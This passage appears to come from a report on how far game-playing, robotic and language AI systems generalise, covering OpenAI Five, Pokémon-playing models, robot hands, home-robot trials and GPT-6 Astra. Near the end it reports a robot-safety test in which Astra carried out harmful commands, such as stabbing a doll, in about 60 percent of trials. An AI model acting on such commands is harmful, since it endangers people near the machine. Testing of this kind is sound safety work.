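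The length of the game was the part that researchers had expected to defeat existing methods. In reinforcement learning a reward k steps in the future counts only γᵏ as much as an immediate one, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The program's effective planning horizon is

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the time between decisions, here 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. When Berner and colleagues took a skilled version and continued its training with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes. OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms that break long plans into stages, and found that the ordinary one worked at sufficient scale. Irpan had expected the same obstacle. After the first five-a-side results in June 2018 he moved from crediting hardware and software equally for progress in AI to about 60–40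 in favour of hardware.

By April 2019 the training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing power. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, so the total is nearly 7 × 10²² operations. This counts only the computation used to adjust the network, about 30 percent of the cost. Most of the rest went on running the practice games and computing the network's decisions in them.

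### From one hero to the world champions

OpenAI began with a simpler, one-on-one form of the game. In August 2017 its program beat several leading professionals, including the former world champion Dendi, who lost 2–0 at The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reported that when people at the championship were invited to beat the program by any means, they found three reliable tricks in more than 1,000 games. One was to lead a growing crowd of creeps around the map until the program's tower fell. Sumail, the best one-on-one player of the time, had called the program unbeatable after losing to it six times, but he and the other professionals had mostly played it in the normal way.

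The five-a-side program had a longer and more mixed record. This is the list of its major matches from August 2018 onwards, as Berner and colleagues give it:

| Date | Opponent | Setting | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | Public | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Private | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | Public | 0–2 |
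| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Private | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Private | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Private | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | Public | 2–0 |

The program's one defeat on 5 August came after the conditions changed that afternoon. In the first two games, the program chose its own heroes and won quickly. For the third, OpenAI asked the audience to choose, and the audience picked a deliberately bad team. According to OpenAI (2018), the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9 percent before play began, and it lost. Any team might lose with such heroes, so the defeat is little evidence of weakness in the program, but it shows how strongly the choice of conditions can affect the score.

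OpenAI had less control over the terms of its two games at The International later that month. A third party supplied the heroes, and OpenAI gave up the rule that each hero had its own invulnerable courier, an animal that delivers supplies. The constant deliveries had let the program attack without pausing to recover. Under the normal rule, a team shares one courier, which enemies can kill, and the program had trained that way for only six days. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) nevertheless said that the courier was not to blame and that the program needed more training, bug fixes and fewer hand-written parts.

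The listed results after that are twelve wins and no losses. OpenAI (2019) attributed the turnaround to "8x more training compute" and reported that the April version beat the August version in 99.9 percent of games. It added that the comparison favoured the April version because both played on the latest edition of Dota, on which the August version had not trained.

The engineers also changed more than the computing power between August and April. Three days after the second defeat, they doubled the width of the network's memory layer, which raised the number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million. Over the following months they gave the program better information about the game, more items, and control over whether to pay to bring a dead hero back, which they had previously handled with a hand-written rule. The larger network is part of scaling, but the better information and added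 control are engineering for this particular game, and we can't tell from the match against OG how much each contributed.

### The game OpenAI Five did not play

The champions played a restricted version of Dota 2. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but the match allowed only 17. It also excluded items that let one player control several units, such as Manta Style and the Necronomicon, because supporting them would have taken further engineering. The AI used hand-written rules, not its neural network, to choose which items its heroes bought and kept at hand, to set the order in which they improved their abilities, and to control the courier.

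Limiting the game to 17 of 117 heroes matters more than it may seem, because heroes interact and each combination is to some extent a different game. There are 4,900,896 ways to draw two teams of five from 17 heroes and about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to draw them from 117, over four billion times as many. With only 17 heroes, OpenAI could have the network estimate its chance of winning for every possible pairing of teams in advance, then choose heroes by looking up the estimates. Irpan (2019) noted that this shortcut would fail with the full set, and that strategies the program had learned might not carry over to the full game.

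These limits point to different explanations for the victory. The hand-written rules were task-specific engineering. Having only 17 heroes made dense practice possible, since the program could encounter each one many millions of times. Direct access to the game's data was both task-specific engineering and an aid to practice, because the program did not have to interpret images and each practice game needed less computation. The victory was still not trivial, since OG played under the same limits on heroes and items, and no earlier program had beaten professionals at anything close to this version of the game.

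### What the public found

Berner and colleagues conceded that beating one team in a show match did not prove a broad understanding of what human players could do. OpenAI therefore opened the program to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena, to learn whether anyone could exploit it. The program played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, winning 7,215 and losing 42, a success rate of 99.4 percent. Those wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, some before play had started. Without those games, the program won 4,075 and lost 42, a success rate of 99.0 percent.

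GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reported that the first human win came only after 459 games. Brockman said that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". The contrast with the tricks of 2017 supports his claim. Before the event, Irpan had written that he fully expected somebody to discover a simple strategy that the program could not handle, but almost none of the 3,193 teams did.

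But he was right about a few. Only 29 teams won at all, and one of them won ten games, while three others won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Ten straight wins over an opponent that beats nearly everyone are unlikely to be luck. According to ONE Esports, the team's players spread out along the three main paths across the map and avoided group fights, which were the program's strength. They killed the program's creeps before the creeps could reach their base, which kept their buildings under a protection that the program failed to break. They also used invisibility to attack buildings and slip away, and bought items that destroy buildings quickly, because the program was slow to defend its own base.

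The method kept working because OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported. OpenAI Five could remember earlier events in a game, but it could not learn from one game to the next. After his defeat, OG's captain, N0tail, had predicted that his team would win one game out of five and would win very reliably if it could play fifty. Fifty games amount to about 38 hours of play, while OpenAI Five had needed 45,000 years. N0tail may have been too optimistic about OG, but the ten-game winners showed that people could adapt within a weekend to an opponent unlike any they had met.

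At the same event, and at a show match before it, OpenAI let people play alongside OpenAI Five, with the program controlling only some of a team's heroes. These games gave the best evidence that the program could do something it had not practised. It had trained only with copies of itself, yet it cooperated with humans well enough that testers said they felt supported. OpenAI had thought this would need separate training. In Chollet's terms, this is generalisation beyond the training examples, though still within the same game, with familiar heroes and the same goal.

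### The experiments on scale

A match cannot show what the program would have done with less computing power. Berner and colleagues tested this directly by varying the batch size, which is the amount of play that the training algorithm averages before each adjustment of the network. A larger batch needs more machines but gives a more reliable adjustment. They measured skill with a rating in which a difference of 8.3 points means that the stronger version wins about 80 percent of games, and then calculated

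speed-up = (adjustments the small batch needed) ÷ (adjustments the large batch needed)

to reach the same rating. A batch eight times as large gave a speed-up of about 2.5. Each adjustment cost eight times as much computing, so reaching that level took 8 ÷ 2.5, or about 3.2, times as much computing in total. Extra machines saved time but did not pay for themselves in full.

This result is less dramatic than Brockman's recollection that performance doubled each time the computing power doubled, although he was recalling an earlier stage of the project and did not say how he measured performance. The experiment also covers only early training, up to a rating of 175, while the version that beat OG had a rating of 254. The benefit of larger batches grew as the program improved, and the researchers suspected that it would keep growing, but they lacked the resources to test this.

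OpenAI also varied the number of heroes. Early training with 80 heroes was only about 20 percent slower than with 17, so OpenAI guessed that a program with the larger set could reach a similar level with 20 percent more training. But early training evidently does not settle how hard it would be to reach professional level with more heroes. After the defeats of 2018, OpenAI had spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. With the new heroes, the program reached roughly the level of the top 5 percent of players, well short of professional standard, and OpenAI went back to 17. It offered several possible reasons, including too small a network and too little time, but had not investigated them.

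OpenAI also did a second training run from scratch, called Rerun. The original program, OpenAI Five, had trained for ten months while the engineers kept changing the game, the inputs and the network. They used a technique they named surgery to fit the old parameters into each new design, so the program did not have to start again. Rerun had the final design from its first day. It trained for two months and used 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, about a fifth of the original amount. By the end, it beat the champion version of OpenAI Five in more than 98 percent of games.

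Eight times as much computing power therefore does not fully explain why the April version won after the August version lost. OpenAI reported that the April version had used about 800 petaflop/s-days, which implies about 100 for the August version. Rerun became better than the April version with about 150, only one and a half times as much as the August version. Much of the original run's computing had gone into adapting to a design that was still changing. Scale was still essential, since 150 petaflop/s-days was an enormous amount for 2019 and more training kept helping. But much of the improvement between the loss and the win came from what the engineers had learned about how to present the game to a network, which they could learn only by running the first program.

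A smaller finding was that learning slowed by about half when the algorithm used each piece of experience two or three times instead of once. With eightfold reuse, the program might never have become competent. Berner and colleagues took this as a sign of how inefficiently their methods learned. People, by contrast, go over a single lost game for hours to learn more from it.

These experiments all tested scaling within one game, and there they support OpenAI well. More practice, bigger batches and a longer horizon each made the program better, with no sign of a ceiling. None tested whether the 159 million parameters held anything useful for a different game. The researchers did not train the finished network on a second game to see whether it learned faster than a fresh one, or give it an unfamiliar hero and count the games it needed. Their surgery came closest to such a test, because the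 program kept its skill through each change of rules. When Valve, Dota's publisher, released a new version shortly before the OG match, the program switched to it with eight days left. But it adapted by practising at its usual rate of some 250 years of play a day.

In June 2018 OpenAI said it hoped that "systems which solve complex video games will be highly general". The 2019 technical account instead proposes that the same methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams that engineers can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel. The reuse of the training software for the robot hand supports this claim about the methods, but not the earlier hope about the systems themselves.

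### Models that were not built for the game

A more direct test is to give a game to a system trained for other purposes. In February 2025 Anthropic reported such a test of Claude, its general-purpose language model, which can also interpret images. The game was Pokémon Red, a 1990s role-playing game in which the player explores a world, collects creatures and defeats a series of "gym leaders". Anthropic gave Claude pictures of the screen, a simple memory for notes, and commands for pressing buttons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three gym leaders, while an older model, Claude 3.0 Sonnet, never left the house where the story begins.

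This was weak play by the standards of competitive gaming, since children finish the game. But it is stronger evidence of generality than the level of play suggests, because Anthropic had not trained the later model specially for Pokémon and attributed the progress to better planning and persistence, which are useful elsewhere. OpenAI Five, by contrast, played Dota superbly but could do nothing else. Pokémon is also more forgiving than Dota, because the game waits for the player's input and a model can take as long as it needs before each button press.

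In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, ran the attempt, and his harness gave the model substantial help. It passed information from the game's memory to the model as text and kept a map of the places the model had visited. It also let the model call on separate copies of Gemini with special instructions for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. Zhang improved the harness during the first run, which took 813 hours, according to Google's technical report on the model. A second run, with the harness unchanged throughout, took about half as long. Zhang warned against using the result to compare Gemini with Claude, because the two models had different tools and received different information.

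His warning applies to any demonstration in which both the harness and the model change. Anthropic's comparison of its own models is better evidence of growing ability, even though none of them finished the game.

Prior knowledge also makes these results harder to interpret. The internet is full of guides to Pokémon, and Gemini's training data included some that misled it. At times it treated finding an item called Tea as necessary, though the item exists only in later remakes of the game. A model that recalls a walkthrough has not worked out the game for itself, but recalling the right part at the right time and acting on it over thousands of steps is also an ability.

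Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, addresses both complications to some extent. The agent, built on Gemini, sees only the picture on the screen, acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions in ordinary language. DeepMind trained it on recordings of people playing a range of commercial games, then tested it in games left out of that training, including ASKA, a survival game about Vikings, and MineDojo, a version of Minecraft made for research. SIMA 2 completed more tasks in these games than the first SIMA had, though it did not do as well as in the games it had trained on. DeepMind also reported that SIMA 2 could apply an idea learned in one game, such as mining, to a related activity in another.

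This test provides the comparison that the Dota project lacked, because it ran one set of parameters on games that SIMA had not been trained to play. The improvement over its predecessor is evidence of growing general capability, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar games shows that practice still mattered. The tasks were mostly short, and DeepMind acknowledged that the agent had a limited memory and struggled with long chains of steps. Models have advanced a good deal since then. The unfamiliar games were also held out only from SIMA's own training, and Gemini's training data certainly included text about Minecraft. To test models on games that are absent from their training data, researchers have to invent new ones, like the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3.

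### A match with terms set in advance

On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a demonstration that would have removed several of the weaknesses of OpenAI's. He announced that Grok 5, a forthcoming general-purpose model from his company xAI, would play the best human team in 2026 at League of Legends, a five-a-side game of the same type as Dota 2. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), the model would see the game only through a camera, react and click no faster than an average person, and learn by reading and experimenting. The article also reports that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted at once, and that a co-founder of the game's publisher replied that he was willing to discuss it.

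There appears to be no public report that the match took place. The announcement did not set a date or detailed conditions, so it is evidence of what Musk thought would be impressive, not of what Grok can do.

The terms are still worth examining because Musk stated them before anyone knew the result. The camera would remove the advantage OpenAI Five had from receiving the game's data directly. The speed limits would prevent the system from winning by reflexes, and they are fairly strict, since professional players are likely to be quicker than the average person. Playing the world champions would prevent xAI from picking a convenient opponent.

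The rule about learning is the most interesting and the least complete. If Grok 5 learned the game from written instructions and a modest number of trial games, dense practice could not explain a win, and the result would be strong evidence even by Chollet's standard. But the announcement set no limit on "experimenting", so a program that experimented for 45,000 years would satisfy the wording. The terms also left open whether the player had to be the same Grok 5 that the public uses, or whether xAI could train a special version and add a harness for this game. They did not exclude prior knowledge either, and people have written a great deal about League of Legends since 2009.

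A few changes would close most of these gaps. xAI could publish the number of practice games and freeze the model and its harness before the match. The same frozen system could play a second video game that outsiders choose on the day. T1 could play many games instead of two or three, so that its players have time to look for the kind of weakness that the best Arena team found. xAI would also have to commit to playing the match, however badly private practice went.

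## Demonstrations of robot manipulation

OpenAI used a robot hand to test whether the method that trained its Dota player would also work on a physical machine. A game follows the same rules every time, but a robot's motors lag, its parts wear out, and objects slip in its grip in ways that nobody can predict exactly. OpenAI published success counts for both of the hand's tasks, turning a block in 2018 and solving a Rubik's Cube in 2019.

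### Turning a block

The Shadow Dexterous Hand is a robot hand with five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements. It had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was so hard to control. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) laid a block on the hand's palm and gave the network controlling the hand a target orientation for the block. Each time the hand turned the block to the target, the network received a new one. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets.

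Learning by trial and error takes far more attempts than a physical hand can make, so the network trained only in a physics simulator, using OpenAI Five's training system. It received a reward for reducing the angle between the block's orientation and the target, a bonus of 5 for reaching the target, and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block.

No simulator copies reality exactly, and a network trained in only one version of a simulation tends to rely on its peculiarities. The researchers therefore changed the physics at the start of each practice session, a technique known as domain randomisation. They multiplied the masses of the block and of the hand's parts by 0.5 to 1.5, multiplied friction by 0.7 to 1.3, and varied the block's size by up to 5 percent. They also added delays, small random pushes, and moments when the position readings froze. They trained a second network, which located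 the block in camera images, on pictures with varied lighting, textures and camera angles. Because the real hand is in effect one more variation, a controller that works under all of these variations has a good chance of working on it.

The controller also had a memory, so it could adapt to the version it was in. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could use the contents of the memory to predict, with 80 percent accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

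In ten trials on the real hand, the median was 13 targets in a row, and trials ranged from 1 to 50. The median in simulation was 50. A network trained without randomisation had a median of 0 on the real hand, and one without memory had a median of 3.5. With randomisation, the network needed about 100 years of simulated experience to learn what took about three years in a fixed simulation. According to MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube*, the MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling was "kind of amazed" and would not have imagined that OpenAI could make it work.

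The network was robust to the kinds of variation its developers had foreseen, but its skill did not extend far beyond the block. It needed further training to turn an eight-sided prism, and even then its median was only 5 turns in a row. With a sphere it never managed more than a few, perhaps because the developers had not randomised the physics of rolling.

### The Rubik's Cube

In 2018 the engineers set the range of each variation by hand. Too wide a range makes learning very slow, and too narrow a range leaves the network unprepared for the real hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) instead used an algorithm to set the ranges, a method they called automatic domain randomisation.

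Suppose the simulator has d adjustable properties, such as friction or the size of the cube. For each practice session, the algorithm draws property i at random from a range between a lower limit Lᵢ and an upper limit Uᵢ. At first the two limits are equal, so there is only one simulation. From time to time the algorithm sets one property to the edge of its range and records how well the network does there. If the average result is above a set threshold, the algorithm moves that edge outwards, and if the result is below a second, lower threshold, it moves the edge inwards. The researchers measured the overall breadth of the variation as

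B = (1/d) Σ ln(Uᵢ − Lᵢ).

As in self-play, the difficulty rises with the network's skill.

They first compared the two approaches on the block. With equal training time and the same settings, a network trained with hand-set ranges reached a median of 1 target on the real hand, while one trained with automatic ranges reached 11.5. A longer and larger run reached 42. They also retested the original 2018 network on the hand, and its median had fallen from 13 to 2, presumably because the hardware and the simulation had changed since. Success on a real robot can evidently depend on details that viewers of a video would not notice.

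The cube network trained for several months on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, calculated which faces to turn, and the network only carried out the steps, one at a time. Each step was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip of the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

For the formal trials, the researchers used one randomly chosen scramble that takes 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, or 43 steps. They started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as difficult as solving it and easier to set up correctly. Each controller had ten trials:

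| Training | How the system sensed the faces | Trials that completed half the steps | Trials that completed all 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 3 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, months (best network) | Sensors in the cube | 6 | 2 |
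| Same best network | Cameras only | 2 | 0 |

The cube with sensors was a commercial "smart" cube that the team rebuilt to report the angle of each face to within about 5 degrees. Cameras still tracked the cube's overall position. For the camera-only trials, the team used an ordinary cube with a corner cut out of each centre sticker, so that the system could determine how far a face had turned.

The scramble needed 26 quarter turns, as only about three of the cube's 43 quintillion arrangements do, so the 20 percent success rate understates how often the hand would solve a typical scramble. The best network completed half the steps 60 percent of the time, which according to Akkaya and colleagues corresponds to solving a cube that needs 15 quarter turns. Both rates are imprecise because they come from only ten trials. With two successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from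 about 3 to 56 percent.

### Gloves, tied fingers and a plush giraffe

Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI also tested the hand under disturbances that were absent from the network's training. They put a rubber glove on the hand, strapped several of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still completed several turns and flips under every condition. The researchers did not count successes and failures in these tests, so the tests don't show how much the disturbances reduced its performance.

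The researchers measured adaptation in simulation, over 10,000 trials. The network's first flip took longest, and after some practice its time per flip fell by 1.6 seconds to about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled a random joint, it failed much more often at first and gradually improved, but it never did as well as with an intact hand.

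The network adjusted to its circumstances while it worked, without any change to its parameters. These results count against the idea that it had merely memorised a sequence of movements. OpenAI called this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and considered it important for building general-purpose systems. However, Akkaya and colleagues defined the term narrowly, as learning about the physics of the situation, because each of their networks had only one task. The network could adapt to what was in effect a different hand, but it would have needed retraining to do a different task.

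### The dispute over "solving"

OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), described the work as laying the foundation for general-purpose robots. Gary Marcus objected to the presentation, chiefly because the system had been given the algorithm for solving the cube and had not learned it, according to Design News' *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*. He also wrote in The Gradient's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* that OpenAI had publicised the hand in a somewhat misleading way. In the essay's reprint in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, he explained that the video and blog post led many people to think the system had learned the cognitive side of the puzzle. Marcus thought the work itself impressive and suggested replacing "solving" in the title with "manipulating". Ilya Sutskever replied that he was "surprised and saddened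 by all the bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed has the AI*.

OpenAI named the solver, Kociemba's algorithm, in its announcement and explained in a footnote that the team had concentrated on perception and dexterity because those were still difficult for machines. It also stated that the video of a full solve ran in real time without editing. It gave the success rates of 60 and 20 percent but did not mention that they came from the cube with sensors. The camera-only system had completed none of its ten full sequences.

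Marcus's criticism was therefore fair about the impression the headline gave, but less fair if he meant that OpenAI had concealed the facts. OpenAI's achievement was in controlling the robot's fingers, but it demonstrated this with a puzzle that people associate with cleverness. When a machine solves a Rubik's Cube, people readily infer a wider competence, as Brooks had warned. Learning the solution as well would not have made the task much harder, since ordinary software had long been able to find it.

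### Why OpenAI left robotics

OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had worked on the hand, revealed this the following year in *What could make AI conscious?*, an episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, he said that the company made enormous progress wherever it had data, and that a shortage of data had held robotics back. Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, quotes him as still believing in the team's approach to robotics but thinking it had "some components missing" as a route to AGI. The team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and self-generated data.

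Most of the project's time went into getting the physical hand to work. Irpan (2019) pointed out that OpenAI solved the cube with a simulated hand in two months, between May and July 2017. It took another year before the real hand could turn a wooden block, and 14 more months before it could solve the cube. More computing power allows more simulated practice, but engineers still have to repair broken tendons and work out which physical effects the simulation leaves out.

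The closure weakens OpenAI's case for treating robotic control as a step towards AGI, because within about a year of the Rubik's Cube announcement, the company had concluded that it would make more progress by working on other things. The closure does not mean that the method had failed, since the results had been improving until then.

### Robots that learn from pretraining

Most robot companies now begin with pretraining, as developers of language models do. A vision-language-action model is a robot controller built on a model pretrained on images and text. It turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers hope that the pretrained model can already recognise a towel, for example, and only needs to learn how to fold one. *π0.5* (2025), an announcement from the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence, calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead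 of agility or dexterity. Each home is different, so a cleaning robot must perform even simple tasks in new rooms and with new objects.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's later model π0.7 folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms, although its training included no demonstrations of folding on those arms. The model had learned to fold on much smaller robots and had used the industrial arms for other tasks. It therefore transferred a skill from one robot body to another, which OpenAI never attempted with its robot hand. Customers still have to adapt the models to their own work. The service described in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) lets them upload data and train a version for each application, with less data and effort than before.

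Generalist, another American company, has tried to show that robots improve with scale much as language models do. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) traces its results through three models. In November 2025, the company reported with GEN-0 that more physical data, larger models and more computing power improved performance on a whole group of tasks together. By April 2026, it had collected more than 500,000 hours of data and followed with GEN-1, which raised the average success rate on several simple tasks from 64 to 99 percent. GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after a person demonstrates it once, for 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its parameters. Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's robot model Gemini Robotics, called this ability a "holy grail" of the field.

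In one of Generalist's demonstrations, a robot had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. Given a banana instead, it swept with that. When it was given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Nobody had taught it to do this task with either object. But showing a robot a task for a few seconds can't teach it how to grip, and Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do. The new ability is selecting and recombining skills learned from an enormous amount of earlier experience.

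### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published a much larger test in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running its new model, Helix 2.5. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56 percent of their trials, although Figure had not trained them in any of these homes.

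The rules were strict. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese news report, there was no credit for partial success, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. Before each trial, an AI model and human reviewers checked that the objects had not appeared in the training data for that task. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) gives the counts:

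| Task | Requirement | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and quilt in position, bed covered | 94 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |

If the 420 trials were independent, the overall rate would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points, which is far more precise than an estimate from ten trials with a cube. Trials in the same home are probably somewhat alike, so the real margin is wider.

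Figure collected training data for each of the three tasks, including bed-making, outside the test homes and used it to adapt a separate version of Helix 2.5 to each task. Only the homes and objects were new. This was still an advance on the previous model, Helix 02, which Figure had trained on data from the place where it would work. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate at a single site with half as much task data.

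Figure trained a second model on the same task data, with the same design and settings, but without pretraining on Index, its large collection of recorded human behaviour. That model completed 9 percent of trials, compared with 56 percent for the pretrained model. Pretraining was the only difference, so it must account for the improvement. None of the tested tasks made up more than 1.9 percent of Index, so most of the pretraining data concerned other activities. This supports the claim that broad experience can improve particular skills. The result does not show whether text and pictures from the internet help robots, because Helix 2.5 started from random parameters and was pretrained on Index alone, whereas Helix 02 had been built on a vision-language model.

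Figure also claimed a scaling law. It trained models on one, two, four and eight equal portions of Index, keeping the model size and task data fixed, and measured the error in predicting the robot's next movement. The error fell with each doubling. A curve fitted to the first three points predicted the fourth to within 0.54 percent of the whole range of variation. The forecast was precise, but the data cover only three doublings and measure prediction error, not completed chores. For chores, Figure compared only full pretraining with none, and two points cannot show whether another doubling would raise the 56 percent result to 60 or to 80.

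Other roboticists were unimpressed. Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, a rival maker of home robots, wrote that useful work requires generalisation and reliability, and pointed out that the robot failed nearly half the time. His company reported that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments, though each of its trials involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid systems, argued that the results prove that imitation learning does not generalise, since a system that generalises should succeed every time in a new place.

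Zhao is right that a robot with this failure rate is not ready to work alone in a home, and Figure acknowledged that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. However, Ensslen's definition combines breadth with reliability, and a robot can have one without the other. Salvador describes an older Figure robot that worked behind additional safety barriers at a BMW factory, where it moved more than 90,000 metal parts into position for welding over about 1,250 hours. That robot was useful at one job in a prepared place. Helix 2.5 is much less dependable, but its results in 30 unprepared homes are better evidence of generality.

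### A general-purpose model at the controls

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September 2026, and people soon connected it to robots. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that it could control robot arms without special robot training. Astra used camera images to decide where the gripper should go, and conventional software worked out how to move the joints. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. It was also slow. When it controlled a walking four-legged robot directly, with 50 commands a second, the robot kept going for only five seconds.

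The puzzle piece requires fine control of contact and force, and others also found Astra weak at this. *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026) reports that Xu Huazhe, the founder of a Chinese robotics company, tested Astra and found it strong at recognising objects and locating them in space but weaker at physical interaction. It could pick up a chopstick, turn it and hand it over, but it could not stack boxes, fold clothes or use chopsticks to push an object.

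Outside evaluators are beginning to compare such models with systems made for robots. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. In a test that required choosing the right object, Astra succeeded 90 percent of the time when it controlled the movements from what it saw, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5. In a simpler test, where Astra chose among ready-made movements from written descriptions, it succeeded only 25 percent of the time.

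Robocurve, an independent evaluator, tested whether models would obey harmful instructions, such as stabbing a doll. 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026) reports that Astra completed about 60 percent of its 100 trials on a real two-armed robot. MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model from the research institute Ai2, never refused but completed only 6 percent. Robocurve designed the test to measure willingness rather than ability, and a model like MolmoAct2 might have done much better with training on the test's five tasks. But Astra's advantage without such training is what one would expect if its general capability extends to robots.

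OpenAI's hand showed much finer control than Astra, but only after years of simulated practice with one object. Astra's placing of a block in a bowl is less impressive, but it uses the same parameters to write software and answer questions. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test that also limits practice. A model controls a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, with five practice attempts at each. It may keep only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. A high score could not come from thousands of years of practice at the task, though knowledge from pretraining could still contribute.

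### What a robot video leaves out

A video of a robot completing a chore shows that the robot can succeed, but not how often it does. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), so viewers need to know how many attempts were made. When Figure showed Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions, it gave neither an error rate nor the number of attempts, as The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted. An OpenAI employee's popular video of Astra painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm is also less impressive given that the result took five iterations, as *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports.

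Editing can remove hesitations and failed grasps, and faster playback can make a slow robot look competent. Makers can state in a caption whether footage was edited or sped up, as OpenAI did for its cube video. Physical Intelligence labels footage of a partner's robot with the location and the playback speed, which is twice normal. The location matters because a robot may have practiced there. Helix 02 worked smoothly in a familiar kitchen, and a viewer would have been wrong to assume that it could do the same in any kitchen.

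Viewers also need to know whether a person was controlling the robot. Earlier videos of robots dancing or doing housework sometimes relied on a hidden operator with a virtual-reality headset, according to 爱范儿. Remote operation is now part of a product, NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid that Figure's competitor 1X is taking orders for. Salvador reports that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. A video of NEO tidying a room could look much the same with or without the expert. If a robot finished 90 out of 100 chores and a person took control during 40 of those 90, it would have finished 50 by itself.

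## Language models and the measurement of prediction error

Developers of game-playing programs and robots choose which tasks the public sees. Developers of language models can also report the average error in predicting text kept out of training, a measurement that leaves less room for such choices. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it presented early evidence that better prediction brings a range of other abilities.

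### GPT-2 and the unicorn story

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, described the AI systems of the time as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". They suspected this was because each system was usually trained on one task with one kind of data. Ordinary web pages, by contrast, contain worked examples of many tasks. A news story may quote a politician in French and then give the English, and a model that predicts the English well has learned a little translation. Tasks can also be described in words, so a user can give the model a task and the problem in the same text.

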